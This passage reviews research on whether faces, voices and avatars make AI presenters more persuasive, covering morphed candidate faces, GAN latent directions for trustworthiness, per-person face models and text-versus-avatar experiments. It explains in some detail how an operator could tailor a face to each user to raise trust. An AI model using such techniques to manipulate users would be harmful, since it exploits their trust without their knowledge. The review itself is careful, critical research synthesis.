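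Morphing software matches points on two photographs, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, and then averages the positions and colours. In the experiment before the 2004 presidential election, the blend was 60% candidate and 40% voter, according to Stanford News. Each voter saw their own face blended with either George W. Bush's or John Kerry's. A second experiment did the same with Charlie Crist and Jim Davis, who ran for governor of Florida in 2006, and a third used eight possible candidates for the 2008 presidential election. None of the people whom the pictures influenced could tell that the faces were blended. In follow-up tests, people reacted badly when they knew that a picture blended their face with a candidate's.

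The Florida experiment had the largest effect. The researchers scored how much each voter liked each candidate, standardised the scores to a standard deviation of 1, and subtracted Crist's score from Davis's, so a negative result meant a preference for Crist. Voters whose faces were in Crist's picture averaged −0.60, and those whose faces were in Davis's averaged 0.37, a difference of 0.97. Bailenson and colleagues called this difference extremely large, but a political scientist who reviewed the work on the website Good Authority called it moderate.

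The difference looks larger than it is, because the gap between two scores varies more than either score. If voters who like one candidate tend to dislike the other, the standard deviation of the gap is between √2 and 2 times that of either score. The effect is then about 0.5 to 0.7 standard deviations, close to the 0.61 that famous athletes produced among uninvolved students in the razor experiment. The effect also combines two changes, since one candidate gained a resemblance to the voter and the other lost it. If both changes mattered equally, a resemblance to one candidate alone would have about half the effect.

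Party and policy had larger effects than facial similarity in both studies that compared them. In the Bush–Kerry experiment, similarity influenced only independents and people weakly attached to a party. When the researchers pooled their data, similarity had no detectable effect on opinions of well-known politicians, including Bush, Kerry and Hillary Clinton. This weakens their claim that similarity matters "even in high-profile elections".

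The reviewer on Good Authority also pointed out that two rival campaigns could both use the technique, and guessed that the effects would then cancel out. That is less reassuring when there is only one speaker, as when a customer opens a bank's app and sees only the bank's avatar. The customer is also unlikely to know the avatar's face already.

Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. Bailenson estimated in 2008 that a morph took about 15 minutes and $20, and imagined 2,000 people in a room making one for every citizen of a swing state. A live avatar like AVTR-1, which animates a single source picture, could presumably use a blended one. The operator would need a photograph of each user, but many people already upload one to their accounts.

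### Faces and voices together

An avatar also needs a voice, which might give a different impression from its face. In *Looks and Sounds Like a Winner*, Klofstad (2017) had people rate how competent members of the US House of Representatives looked. He paired the most and least competent-looking faces with either lower-pitched voices, which people tend to hear as competent, or higher-pitched ones. A separate group then voted between random pairs of these simulated candidates.

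Competent-looking faces and competent-sounding voices both won votes, but the effect of the face was nearly three times as large. The random pairing of faces and voices makes this good evidence that each had its own effect on the choice. The ratio is less informative because it depends on how strongly the researcher varied each cue. Klofstad compared faces from opposite ends of a ranking of politicians, and a smaller contrast between faces or a larger one between voices would have given a different ratio. To compare the cues properly, researchers would have to measure both against something else that voters want, such as agreement on policy. A later section describes a study that does this for voice pitch.

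People may predict votes better when they can see the candidates but not hear what they say. Lenz and Lawson describe a study in which participants watched short clips of debates between candidates for governor, with normal sound, muffled sound or no sound. Participants predicted the election results best without sound. Perhaps the words drew their attention to policies that they judged differently from the average voter.

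### Choosing a person and accepting a claim

Elected officials make decisions that voters can't foresee, so it makes sense for voters to care about a candidate's competence. A face would be relevant if it revealed competence. Voters also seem to guess candidates' politics from their faces. Landwehr and Wänke cite a study in which Republican voters were more likely to choose a candidate with a stereotypically Republican-looking face, even if the candidate was a Democrat. Competence and politics both matter in choosing a candidate, but voters who judge them from faces are trusting a poor indicator.

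A face is less relevant to a claim, such as a bank avatar's statement that an account pays 4% interest, but it can still affect belief if it changes how honest the speaker seems. Suppose that a customer gives a claim a probability *p* of being true before hearing it and thinks the speaker is honest with probability *h*. An honest speaker makes the claim only if it is true, and a dishonest one makes it either way. After hearing it, the customer should believe it with probability

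*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *h*)).

If *p* is 50% and a more honest-looking face raises *h* from 60% to 70%, belief in the claim rises from about 71% to 77%. If the customer has already read the terms and *p* is 95%, the same change in *h* raises belief by only half a percentage point. In this model, a speaker's face matters much more for claims that people can't check than for claims they have checked.

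One could therefore argue that the election findings apply to AI systems. Many people ask an assistant about tax, medicine or investments because they know little about the subject, which makes them similar to the least informed voters in the studies by Lenz and Lawson and by Ahler and colleagues. Anyone listening to an avatar on a screen can see its face, whereas voters may never see a candidate's. An avatar also has no party label to outweigh its looks, and its operator can tailor the face to each user without the user noticing, as Bailenson and colleagues did. Choosing which assistant to rely on is much like voting, and that choice could give one system influence over hundreds of later beliefs.

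These findings may not carry over to persuasive messages from an assistant. Candidates' faces affected votes most when voters had little else to go on, and mattered less once voters knew about policies. An assistant that explains a bank account for five minutes gives the customer more to go on than a face. Voters also have to pick somebody, so a slight preference is enough to settle a choice between two similar candidates, whereas a customer can reject the bank's offer or put off the decision. The studies measured votes, voting intentions and opinions of candidates, but none tested whether a candidate's face made people more likely to believe what the candidate said.

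The sceptic has the stronger argument about single claims, because the election studies don't estimate *b*, the change in attitude to a message per unit of impression. The studies are much better evidence about which adviser people will choose. A bank could measure both effects by asking customers which presenter they would prefer as an adviser and, separately, whether they believe what the presenter said about the account. If a new face changes only the first answer, it has made the presenter more popular without making the message more persuasive.

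## Computer-generated faces and the control of first impressions

Landwehr and Wänke had to choose facial features in advance and edit them one at a time to find out which ones attract votes. Researchers no longer need to do this. In *Deep models of superficial face judgments*, Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues (2022) used more than a million ratings to build models that can make a realistic face look more trustworthy, dominant or smart without anyone choosing which features to edit. The models cover 34 attributes, from impressions of character to age and hair colour.

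### How an impression becomes adjustable

The faces came from StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, two neural networks train against each other. One produces pictures, and the other learns to distinguish them from real photographs. After training on 70,000 portraits from the photo-sharing site Flickr, StyleGAN2 can turn a list of 512 numbers into a picture of a person who doesn't exist. The *latent space* is the set of all such lists. Each face corresponds to a point in it, and nearby points usually produce similar faces.

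Peterson and colleagues generated about 10,000 faces and kept 1,004 without obvious flaws. More than 4,000 people then rated them online with a slider, each judging a single attribute, until every face had at least 30 ratings on every attribute. The researchers did not define "trustworthy" or any other attribute for the raters.

For each attribute, the researchers used linear regression to predict a face's average rating from its 512 numbers, *z*₁ to *z*₅₁₂:

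predicted rating = *w*₀ + *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₅₁₂*z*₅₁₂.

The weights *w*₁ to *w*₅₁₂ form a direction in the latent space, and moving a face along this direction changes the impression:

new face = old face + *β* × *w*.

The amount *β* can be positive or negative. Suppose a face had only two numbers, *z*₁ = 1 and *z*₂ = 2, and its predicted trustworthiness was 4 + 0.6*z*₁ + 0.2*z*₂ = 5.0. With *β* = 1, we add 0.6 to the first number and 0.2 to the second, which gives 1.6 and 2.2 and raises the predicted rating to 5.4. The generator then draws the face from the new numbers.

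For most attributes, the models explained about 50% to 80% of the variance in average ratings of faces left out of the fitting. No model could explain all of it, because two random halves of the raters don't fully agree, but these models came fairly close to that limit. For every attribute except masculinity, accuracy was still improving as the researchers added faces, so a company with more ratings could probably do better.

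To check that people notice the changes, Peterson and colleagues ran 20 further experiments with 1,000 participants in total. They set 50 faces to an average level of an attribute, and to half a standard deviation above and below it. Ratings rose with the setting in all but one experiment, which tested how familiar real people's faces looked. Half the experiments used photographs of real people, so a bank could alter a photograph of its own spokesperson. But each participant judged a single attribute and saw three versions of every face, which probably made the differences easier to notice.

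### Side effects of changing an impression

Making a bank's presenter look more trustworthy will probably also make her look less dominant. Across the 1,004 faces, average ratings of the two traits correlated at −0.81, compared with about −0.2 in earlier studies. Smartness hardly correlated with trustworthiness (0.02), although earlier studies had found a strong positive relationship. Peterson and colleagues suspected that these differences arose because their set included children's faces, but that explained only some of them, and not the one for dominance. A bank should therefore test any edit on the kind of adult face it plans to use.

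An operator can try to change one trait while holding another constant. If *s* is the direction for trustworthiness and *t* the direction for dominance, the adjusted direction is

*s* − *t* × (*s* · *t*) / (*t* · *t*),

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. Moving along this direction leaves the predicted dominance unchanged, but the face may have to change more. In the example with two numbers, suppose that dominance depends only on the first. The operator must then leave that number alone and raise the second by 2.0, instead of 0.2, to get the same 0.4-point gain in trustworthiness.

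A direction's name can also be misleading. *A Cautionary Note on Predicting Social Judgments from Faces* warns that a model fitted to one judgment may have learned a different, correlated one. For example, Peterson's trustworthiness direction also changes smiling, gaze, face shape and how feminine the face looks, and the smartness direction sometimes adds glasses.

Most of the raters were White Americans, and the generator produces too few Black faces. Editing a face to look more "trustworthy" therefore moves it towards what these raters trust, which could reflect their racial stereotypes. *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias* proposes modelling impressions in a similar way to make the faces of artificial agents more diverse, but a company could use the same technique only to increase sales.

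### Faces fitted to one person

Peterson's directions describe the average rater, but people agree so little about trustworthiness that the average poorly predicts which faces a particular customer will trust. *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* (Albohn, Uddenberg and Todorov, 2022) introduced a way to model one person's idea of a trustworthy face from a few hundred judgments.

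Albohn, Uddenberg and Todorov (2025), in *Supporting Information for Individualized Models of Social Judgments and Context-Dependent Representations*, explain the procedure. A participant sees between 300 and 1,000 generated faces, one at a time, and sorts each as trustworthy, untrustworthy or neither. The researchers average the latent numbers of the faces in each group. If *A* is the average of the trustworthy faces, *B* of the untrustworthy ones and *N* of the rest, then

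new face = *N* + *C* × (*A* − *B*),

where *C* sets the strength of the impression. Starting from *N* allows for the fact that people differ in which faces they find neutral. StyleGAN2 produces mostly smiling faces, which would bias the result, so the researchers built their stimuli from photographs of neutral faces or retrained the generator on such photographs.

People were only moderately consistent when they judged the same faces again. Even after the researchers excluded some participants, the average correlation between the two sets of judgments was 0.42 for trustworthiness and 0.69 for masculinity. Judgments of trust were more consistent in a later study that asked whom participants would trust with a specific job, with average correlations of 0.56 for fixing a car, 0.60 for watching a child and 0.52 for investing money. Specific questions may be easier to answer consistently, but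 the later study also used the retrained generator. Consistency for masculinity rose to 0.87 with that generator, so the difference may have come from the faces.

Some of the variation between people's models is therefore noise. In the first study, participants who judged masculinity inconsistently had models that differed more from everyone else's, but this was not true for trustworthiness. Albohn and colleagues took this to mean that the differences between people's models of trustworthiness were mostly genuine. In their second study, however, inconsistent participants also had more unusual models for judgments people tend to disagree on, such as attractiveness.

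A face fitted to one person's idea of trustworthiness can look quite unlike the average trustworthy face. Chicago Booth's *Do You Look Trustworthy?* describes one participant whose model was a middle-aged, smiling White woman with big eyes, and another whose model was an older, rather stoic Asian woman. A blend of the two might not appeal much to either participant. The face people would trust to look after a child also differed from the one they would trust to fix a car, and new raters largely agreed about which faces suited which job. For a bank's presenter, asking whom people would trust with their money may therefore be more useful than asking who looks trustworthy in general.

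The individual models also had side effects. The researchers tested the models by showing raters faces made with *C* between −4 and +4. The published regression results imply that moving from one end of a participant's trustworthiness model to the other raised the average trustworthiness rating by about 1.7 points, but lowered the average masculinity rating by even more, about 2.6 points.

Fitting a face to each customer is worthwhile only if people respond better to faces made from their own model than to faces made from somebody else's. The second study compared the two for masculinity, age, familiarity and attractiveness, but not for trustworthiness. It found no detectable difference for age, as expected, since most people agree on how old a face looks. People agree less about trustworthiness, so a personal face could produce a much larger gain there, but the study didn't measure it. Few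 customers would sort 300 faces for a bank, so an operator would probably have to learn their preferences from how they react to different presenters.

### Do people trust generated faces more by default?

If people trusted any generated face more than a real one, operators would gain an advantage just by using one, without any fitting. *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* (Nightingale and Farid, 2022) made this idea well known. Participants rated StyleGAN2 faces slightly more trustworthy than photographs of real people, at 4.82 against 4.48 on a seven-point scale, according to Scientific American.

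McGuire, Taylor and colleagues, in *AI-Generated Faces are Becoming More Trustworthy*, added faces from a diffusion model, a newer kind of generator that starts with random noise and gradually removes it to form a picture. Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers* reports that participants trusted the diffusion faces most and the real ones least. In a separate test, 169 people distinguished real from generated faces with 58.4% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. They found the diffusion faces less realistic than the StyleGAN2 ones, so realism cannot explain why people trusted the diffusion faces more.

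In *Associative Memory and Trustworthiness of Artificial Faces in Young and Older Adults*, Alberts and Castel (2025) found that young adults trusted artificial faces less than real ones, while older adults rated the two about equally. The 96 students and 96 older adults saw photographs of people with neutral expressions, along with versions of such faces made with FaceGen, an older 3D modelling program.

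In *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures*, Long, Xiao and colleagues (2026) came closest to isolating the effect of AI generation itself. They collected professional photographs of 12 people and used Remini, a phone app, to generate new portraits of the same people with similar poses and expressions. In December 2023, 817 American adults each rated three of the pictures, either all real or all generated. The researchers measured trustworthiness as the average of five ratings, including honesty and competence.

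The four studies used different scales, so only the difference within each row is informative:

| Study | Generated faces | Real photographs | Scale | Real | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightingale and Farid | StyleGAN2 | Other people, from Flickr | 1–7 | 4.48 | 4.82 |
| McGuire and colleagues | StyleGAN2 | Other people, from Flickr | 1–7 | 4.03 | 4.36 |
| McGuire and colleagues | Diffusion | Other people, from Flickr | 1–7 | 4.03 | 4.70 |
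| Alberts and Castel, young adults | FaceGen | Same people, neutral | 0–10 | 4.97 | 3.83 |
| Alberts and Castel, older adults | FaceGen | Same people, neutral | 0–10 | 5.39 | 5.14 |
| Long and colleagues | Remini | Same people, professional | 1–9 | 6.19 | 6.31 |

The difference of 0.12 points in the profile-picture experiment was not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.34, so generation could have raised trustworthiness by at most about 0.2 standard deviations.

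The gap between StyleGAN2 and real faces is almost the same in the first two rows of the table. However, *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness* (Ivory and Nightingale, 2026) explains that McGuire's team reused images from the earlier study. The agreement therefore shows that new raters reacted similarly to much the same pictures, which is weak evidence about generated faces in general.

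### Smiles, image quality and the choice of photographs

Smiles could account for some of the disagreement. StyleGAN2 learned from online portraits, in which people usually smile. The real faces in the first two studies came from the same collection, so many of them presumably smiled too. But a generator tends to produce typical examples of its training data, so its faces may smile more consistently than the real ones. The FaceGen faces all had neutral expressions, so smiling could not have helped them.

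Ivory and Nightingale tested another popular explanation, that generated faces look trustworthy because they are closer to an average face. They located 478 points on each of McGuire's 1,200 images and measured how far each face was from the average real face of the same sex and ethnic group. Generated faces were slightly more average than real ones. But more average faces were judged more trustworthy in only 10 of the 24 combinations of image source, sex and ethnic group, and less trustworthy in one. StyleGAN2 and diffusion faces were about equally average, so averageness can't explain why people trusted the diffusion faces more. The analysis did not include happiness.

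The diffusion faces came from Adobe Firefly, which was trained on stock photographs and openly licensed images. Stock photographs are usually well lit and show models chosen for their looks, while Flickr portraits include ordinary snapshots. McGuire's participants may therefore have been comparing something like professional portraits with amateur ones. When Long and colleagues compared generated pictures with professional photographs of the same people, they detected no advantage in trustworthiness for the generated pictures. Raters found the generated pictures slightly better as pictures, by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale, but this hardly affected their impressions of the person.

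Generators can also idealise a feature far beyond what is realistic. In *Perception of AI-generated smile versus real orthodontic treatment outcomes*, dentists, students and laypeople rated the attractiveness of generated smiles at 78.8 on average, and that of real treatment results at 37.9. The profile-picture experiment left less room for this because the researchers chose portraits that resembled the real photographs. Someone who generated a hundred portraits and kept the most flattering one might gain more.

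FaceGen's artificial look may explain why young adults distrusted its faces, although the study did not test this. More realistic avatars don't necessarily have the same problem. In *Avatars versus the people*, Nasser Oesterreich, Fysh and Bindemann (2026) made avatars by scanning real people's heads. Participants formed similar impressions of trustworthiness, dominance and attractiveness from still images of the avatars and photographs of the same people. Only 14 of 50 participants mentioned, before being told, that some of the faces were computer-generated.

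Generated faces do not seem to look more trustworthy than real ones in general. *The effects of facial appearance on measures of generalized trust* found that ratings of trust in strangers were roughly the same for several sets of faces, including AI-generated ones. Only a set of "low trust" faces had a clearly lower average. For an operator, choosing the right face and expression probably matters more than whether the face is generated.

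### When people know that a face is artificial

Many customers will know that a bank's assistant is an AI system. Long and colleagues tested the effect of disclosure by randomly captioning pictures as AI-generated or as the work of a photography company, whatever their real origin. The AI caption lowered the perceived quality of the picture but had no detectable effect on how trustworthy people found the person in it, on average. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, the AI caption led people who said they knew little about AI to judge the person less favourably, while those who said they knew a lot tended to judge the person more favourably. These opposite reactions may have cancelled out in the average.

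Knowing that a face is artificial may weaken some cues more than others. Science of Intelligence's *Deepfake smiles matter less* describes an experiment on smiling, angry and neutral faces that participants believed were either real or computer-generated. Smiles affected participants less when they thought the faces were computer-generated. If this also holds for avatars, making a presenter smile may benefit the operator less than ratings of apparently real faces suggest.

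### From ratings to influence

These methods let an operator control *a*, the difference in impression between two faces. None of the rating studies measured *b*, the effect of that impression on a person's attitude to a message.

People also rate a face differently after learning something about the person shown. Alberts and Castel told participants that some of the people in the pictures had committed a scam. Ratings of these people then fell by 0.92 points on the eleven-point scale if their faces were real and by 0.44 if they were artificial. An operator who raises a presenter's rating by half a point could lose the whole gain if customers read one bad report about the company.

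Tucciarelli, Vehar and colleagues (2022), in *On the realness of people who do not exist*, came closer to measuring influence. Participants first judged whether each of 100 faces was real or generated. Three months later, they saw the same faces again. After each face, they saw 200 letters for four seconds and a number presented as that person's estimate of how many letters there were. They then gave their own estimates. Participants followed the supposed estimate more closely when they had earlier judged the face to be real, but whether the face was actually real made no difference.

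This suggests that an avatar may gain influence by passing for a person, but the evidence is indirect. Participants judged for themselves which faces were real, so something else about the faces they judged real, such as how familiar they looked, may have made those faces' suggestions more persuasive. Telling people that some faces were artificial also reduced their trust. The task gave participants little time to count and no arguments to weigh, so the elaboration likelihood model would predict an unusually strong effect of cues.

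## Experiments comparing text, voice and video

Researchers have tested whether a face or voice makes a message more persuasive by giving people the same content as text, audio or video and comparing their opinions afterwards. The difference in persuasive effect between two modalities is a *modality effect*. If the bank's customers like the locked account more after watching a presenter than after reading her words, that is a modality effect, but the bank can't tell from it whether another presenter would have done better. To find that out, the bank needs to measure the cue effect, which is the difference in persuasive effect between two versions of a speaker within one modality.

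### Political videos and their transcripts

In 2021, Chloe Wittenberg and three colleagues published the main comparison of text and video from before conversational AI became widespread. Deepfakes had prompted their interest, but they first wanted to know whether genuine video persuades people more than text does.

MIT News' *Is watching believing?* describes two survey experiments with 7,609 Americans. For each of several messages, participants watched a video, read a transcript or received no information. The first experiment used 48 political advertisements, and the second used 24 popular YouTube clips about Covid-19. The transcripts repeated every spoken word and described the main images, as Hendrix explains in *Researchers* (2021), so readers and viewers received almost the same information.

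The researchers distinguished between believing a video and being persuaded by it. David Rand, a co-author, gives the example of a stain remover advertisement. Viewers may believe the stain really came out of the shirt without wanting to buy the product.

Participants were modestly more likely to believe that an event had happened if they saw it on video. Video's advantage in changing attitudes and behaviour was a third as large. Both experiments were surveys, so "behaviour" presumably means what participants said they would do. The researchers found no significant differences by age, party or political knowledge.

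An advantage that is small in absolute terms can still be large in relative terms. MIT News also reports that the difference in persuasion between watching the video and reading the transcript was about as large as the difference between reading the transcript and receiving no information. This would mean that the video's effect was about twice the transcript's, though both were small. The ratio of two small estimates is very uncertain, but whether it is closer to one or two would matter to a campaign that reaches millions of people.

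Wittenberg's later work suggests that it is closer to one. *Analyzing pathways to persuasion* (Zimmerman, 2023) describes an experiment with more than 2,000 Americans in which video and text changed policy opinions about equally, immediately and several days later. A study of that size could easily miss an advantage of less than a tenth of a standard deviation, so the two results are compatible.

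So far, AI-generated video has not been more persuasive than text. *Let's Get Reel* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment on foreign policy that compared an AI-generated video, a long text with AI-generated images, a long text without images, and a short text. The video's effect on policy preferences was statistically indistinguishable from that of the long text without images and marginally weaker than that of the long text with images, although the researchers had expected the video to have the largest effect. The video and both long texts had larger effects than the short text, so the amount of detail seems to have mattered more than the modality.

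These experiments provide little evidence about faces in particular. A political advertisement combines words with pictures, music and editing, and the speaker may appear only briefly or not at all. A bank's avatar, by contrast, is on screen the whole time, with little else to look at.

### Typed and spoken conversations with AI

Customers can also talk to a live avatar, unlike a leaflet, and conversation has a sizeable effect even without a face or voice. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults either read a message written by an AI model or had a typed conversation with the model. The conversation changed their opinions by 2.9 percentage points more than the message with GPT-4o (a 41% increase) and by 3.6 points more with GPT-4.5 (a 52% increase). These figures imply that a message moved opinions by about 7 points and a conversation by about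 10. If an experiment compared a live avatar with a written page, some of the avatar's advantage would therefore come from conversation, which a plain chatbot also offers.

Text alone can be very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments in which people typed to either an AI model or a human persuader, without being told which. The AI was more persuasive without using a face or voice. However, the human experts also could not use their own faces or voices, which might normally help them persuade.

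Spoken AI can change opinions too. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had people in Britain talk aloud with GPT-4o about feminism for about ten minutes. The researchers told the model to maintain either that feminism had not gone far enough or that it had gone too far, but did not tell it to persuade anybody. Opinions moved towards whichever position the model was assigned. The 616 participants included a control group who recorded their own views without talking to the model, but nobody had a typed conversation, so the experiment cannot show whether speech persuades more than text. The researchers describe the evidence on that question as sparse. OpenAI has also run a persuasion test with voice, which a later section covers.

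An experiment can show that two modalities each persuade people more than a control does without showing whether they are equally persuasive. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, found that GPT-5 changed beliefs more than a control conversation did, both with 32 people who typed and with 24 who spoke. This is good evidence that both modalities work, but with such small groups, one could be considerably more persuasive than the other and both would still beat the control. The people who spoke could also see a transcript, so their condition tested voice and text together.

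Live conversations are also hard to compare across text and voice, because people talk differently from how they type. Jain and Wang (2026), in *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation*, analysed 957 debates between university students and an AI opponent. Spoken debates were wordier and more repetitive than typed ones, and covered a wider range of ideas. If a talking assistant persuades a bank's customers more than a typing one does, the reason may be that the customers and the assistant said more about the account. Researchers can hold the words constant by using a recorded message, but then they are no longer testing live conversation.

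### Text, voice and avatar versions of an older self

In the *Future You* system, people talk to an AI simulation of themselves 30 years older. Albrecht, Yin and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 92 American adults to four groups of 23. One group talked to their older self by text, one by voice and one through an animated avatar, while a control group talked to a neutral voice assistant. Conversations with the older self lasted roughly seven to ten minutes, and the voice and avatar versions used a clone of the participant's voice.

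All three future-self versions strengthened people's sense of connection to their future selves compared with the control, with no significant differences among the three. Participants' ratings of how much they trusted the system and how persuasive it was did not differ significantly across the four groups (*p* = 0.71 for trust and 0.20 for persuasion). Albrecht and colleagues concluded that how compelling the conversation feels matters far more than its form.

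The experiment was too small to support that conclusion. For two groups of 23, the 95% margin of error on a difference, in standard deviations, is about

1.96 × √(1/23 + 1/23) = 0.58,

or 0.6 after allowing for the fact that the researchers also had to estimate the standard deviation. Even if the avatar and text groups had given identical average ratings, the true difference could have been as large as 0.6 in either direction. That is about the size of the effect that famous athletes had on uninvolved students in the razor experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference with groups this small, the difference would have to be about 0.85 standard deviations. The chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2 is only about 10%. Raising it to 80% would take nearly 400 people per group.

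The group averages for persuasion also differed. The published test statistic, *F* = 1.58, implies that the largest gap between any two of the four groups was between 0.45 and 0.64 standard deviations. For trust, the largest gap was between 0.24 and 0.35. The gap in persuasion may well be due to chance, and it may involve the control group, but this result rules out only very large differences between text, voice and avatar.

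The study's design also makes it hard to interpret. Participants in the text and voice groups saw a still portrait of their older self, so every group's future self had a face. People with the avatar complained of lag and poor lip-syncing, which may have made the avatar less appealing. The groups also discussed different topics. Career and business made up 52.6% of messages in the text group, while the voice and avatar groups more often discussed life and the future.

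The persuasion measure was a rating of the system rather than a change in opinion, and the two can differ. In the conversations about feminism, GPT-4o nearly always flattered or accommodated the user. Frantzi and colleagues found that this affected how people experienced the conversation but was not associated with how much their opinions changed.

### An avatar, a chatbot and a beluga whale

*Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, October 2026) reported a larger experiment that did measure changes in attitudes and choices. The researchers randomly assigned 576 Americans to talk about sustainable consumption with one of five AI agents or to have no conversation. One agent was a text chatbot. The other four each combined a synthetic voice with a still picture of a beluga whale, the climate activist Greta Thunberg, the actress Emma Watson or an unnamed woman (the "generic avatar").

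Before and after the conversation, participants chose between two similarly priced products in each of four categories, such as shampoo. One product in each pair had less packaging, and a participant's score was the number of these they chose. Participants also answered questions about their environmental attitudes on a seven-point scale.

The most useful comparison is between the generic avatar and the text chatbot, because both had an ordinary, unnamed persona, parallel instructions and the same facts. People who talked to the generic avatar chose about 0.40 more low-packaging products, which is 10 percentage points of all their choices. Their attitudes were not detectably different. The following table gives each avatar's advantage over the text chatbot immediately after the conversation, with 95% confidence intervals:

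| Avatar | Low-packaging choices (0–4) | Attitudes (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic woman | 0.40 (0.10 to 0.67) | 0.11 (−0.08 to 0.29) |
| Emma Watson | 0.50 (0.22 to 0.80) | 0.20 (0.02 to 0.37) |
| Greta Thunberg | 0.60 (0.32 to 0.89) | 0.27 (0.06 to 0.48) |
| Beluga whale | 0.51 (0.23 to 0.80) | 0.41 (0.25 to 0.59) |

This is the clearest evidence so far that a conversational AI with a face and voice can influence people more than text alone. But Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn point out that the generic avatar added a picture, a synthetic voice and spoken conversation all at once, so the experiment can't show which of these caused the greater influence. A voice without a picture might have influenced people just as much.

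The picture probably didn't affect choices by making the agent seem more credible. Participants rated each agent's attractiveness, trustworthiness and expertise, and the generic avatar and the text chatbot both averaged 4.69 out of 7. In the simple chain from appearance to behaviour, *a* is therefore about zero, so the effect on choices must have had another cause. Speaking aloud about packaging may have kept it in people's minds, or made it more obvious what the researchers hoped they would choose.

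The text chatbot was also a weak comparison. People who used it made no more low-packaging choices than people who had no conversation (a difference of 0.002), although typed conversations with AI clearly changed opinions in the British experiments. The chatbot had a neutral persona and spent much of its time asking reflective questions. A chatbot that argued more forcefully might have narrowed the gap.

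Participants did not buy the products, so their choices cost them no money. Even people who had no conversation chose an average of 0.57 more low-packaging products the second time, perhaps because repeating the task made its purpose clearer. None of the agents made people significantly more willing to donate to a climate cause or share climate information.

About two months later, 287 participants returned. Only the beluga group then made significantly more low-packaging choices than the group without a conversation, by 0.66 (0.22 to 1.10). The estimate for the generic avatar was 0.26 (−0.24 to 0.76), which is too imprecise to show whether its early advantage had lasted. No group had significantly greener attitudes than the control. Some participants had talked to their agent again in between, so the later results don't measure how long the effect of a single conversation lasts.

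The whale's later advantage over the average of the other avatars was 0.33 choices, with an interval that just includes zero (−0.01 to 0.66), so it may not have been more persuasive than they were.

### Why a small modality effect can hide large cue effects

Suppose 10% of customers open an account after reading a bank's message. Three presenters, Anna, Beth and Clara, each read it aloud on video to a different group, and 13%, 10% and 7% of their viewers open an account. The average for video is 10%, so the modality effect is zero. Yet replacing Clara with Anna would raise the share of viewers who open an account from 7% to 13%, and a bank that used only Anna would do better with video than with text.

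In general, the persuasive effect of a video with speaker *s* can be written as

*V*ₛ = *T* + *M* + *C*ₛ,

where *T* is the effect of the text, *M* is the average effect of moving from text to video, and *C*ₛ is how much better or worse speaker *s* does than the average speaker. An experiment with *K* speakers measures

*M* + (*C*₁ + *C*₂ + … + *C*ₖ) / *K*.

With many randomly chosen speakers, the second part tends towards zero, so the experiment gives a good estimate of *M* but doesn't measure how widely speakers vary. An experiment with only one speaker can't separate *M* from *C*ₛ.

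In the example, *C* has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If the bank tested one randomly chosen presenter, its estimate of *M* would typically be off by about 3 points, even with a million customers. With 48 presenters, the typical error would fall to 3/√48, or about 0.4 points. Researchers call the use of many examples *stimulus sampling*. It is a strength of the 2021 experiments, which used 72 videos.

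The environmental study used only one generic avatar, so some of the 0.40 advantage over text could have come from that particular woman's picture and voice. The other three avatars had similar advantages on product choice, and the four did not differ significantly, which makes it more likely that most of the effect came from the interface they shared.

For attitudes, by contrast, the generic avatar had no detectable advantage over text, but the four avatars differed from one another, and the whale changed attitudes by 0.31 points more than the generic woman. A company that tested only the generic avatar might have concluded that embodiment has no effect on attitudes.

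That difference of 0.31 doesn't isolate the effect of appearance, because the whale also said different things. It spoke as an animal whose home was getting warmer. By an automated count, 55% of the whale's passages that were examined contained this kind of first-person testimony, compared with 10% of the generic avatar's. The same words might have been just as moving from the generic avatar, or they might only have seemed odd.

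The speaker also seems to matter in ordinary videos. *More than scientists*, a study of climate videos, found that the messenger's characteristics accounted for more than 21% of the variation in how motivated each viewer felt from one video to the next. Older, attractive men filmed in nature were the most motivating. Measures of the message, such as its length and sentence length, accounted for only 3%. But the speakers delivered different messages, and word counts are a crude measure of an argument, so the comparison probably exaggerates the speaker's importance.

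Researchers could separate the effect of a face from that of speech by adding a face to an existing voice assistant. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) presents software that reads the audio from a commercial voice AI and moves an avatar in time with it. People may say different things to an assistant with a face, so the conversations could still diverge.

### Video may reach people who would not read

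Most of these experiments asked people to watch or read a message, but outside an experiment people can ignore it. A message's average effect on everyone who comes across it is the share of people who take it in multiplied by its average effect on those people. Modality experiments mostly compare only the second factor. If 5% of customers would read a bank's offer and 15% would watch it as a video, and both formats were equally persuasive to the people who took them in, the video would have three times the total effect.

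Rand and his colleagues raised this possibility. Wittenberg's thesis, *Is the Medium Still the Message?* (2023), later examined it using five years of political posts on Facebook, where videos tended to attract more interest and attention than text-based news articles. But when people in her experiment chose what to view and share, they showed no consistent preference for video. The Facebook videos may have covered more entertaining subjects or come from more popular pages, so the experiment is a better guide to the effect of the format. However, deliberately choosing what to view in a survey is not much like scrolling through a feed.

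A face may matter more for starting a conversation than for keeping it going, because an assistant has less attention to gain once a customer has opened it. In the British experiments, participants in text-only conversations continued for an average of seven turns and nine minutes, although they would have received the same pay for stopping after two turns as for continuing to ten.

People who would watch a video but not read the same text are probably less interested in the subject than those who would read it. According to the elaboration likelihood model, they should rely more on cues such as the presenter's face. An experiment that makes everyone pay attention could therefore underestimate both the reach of video and the effect of choosing a good presenter.

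The bank could measure the total effect by randomly showing its offer as text or video on the app's home screen. It would need to count every customer who opened the screen, including those who scrolled past. If it compared only the customers who finished the video with those who finished the text, the two groups would be different kinds of people, and random assignment would no longer make them comparable.

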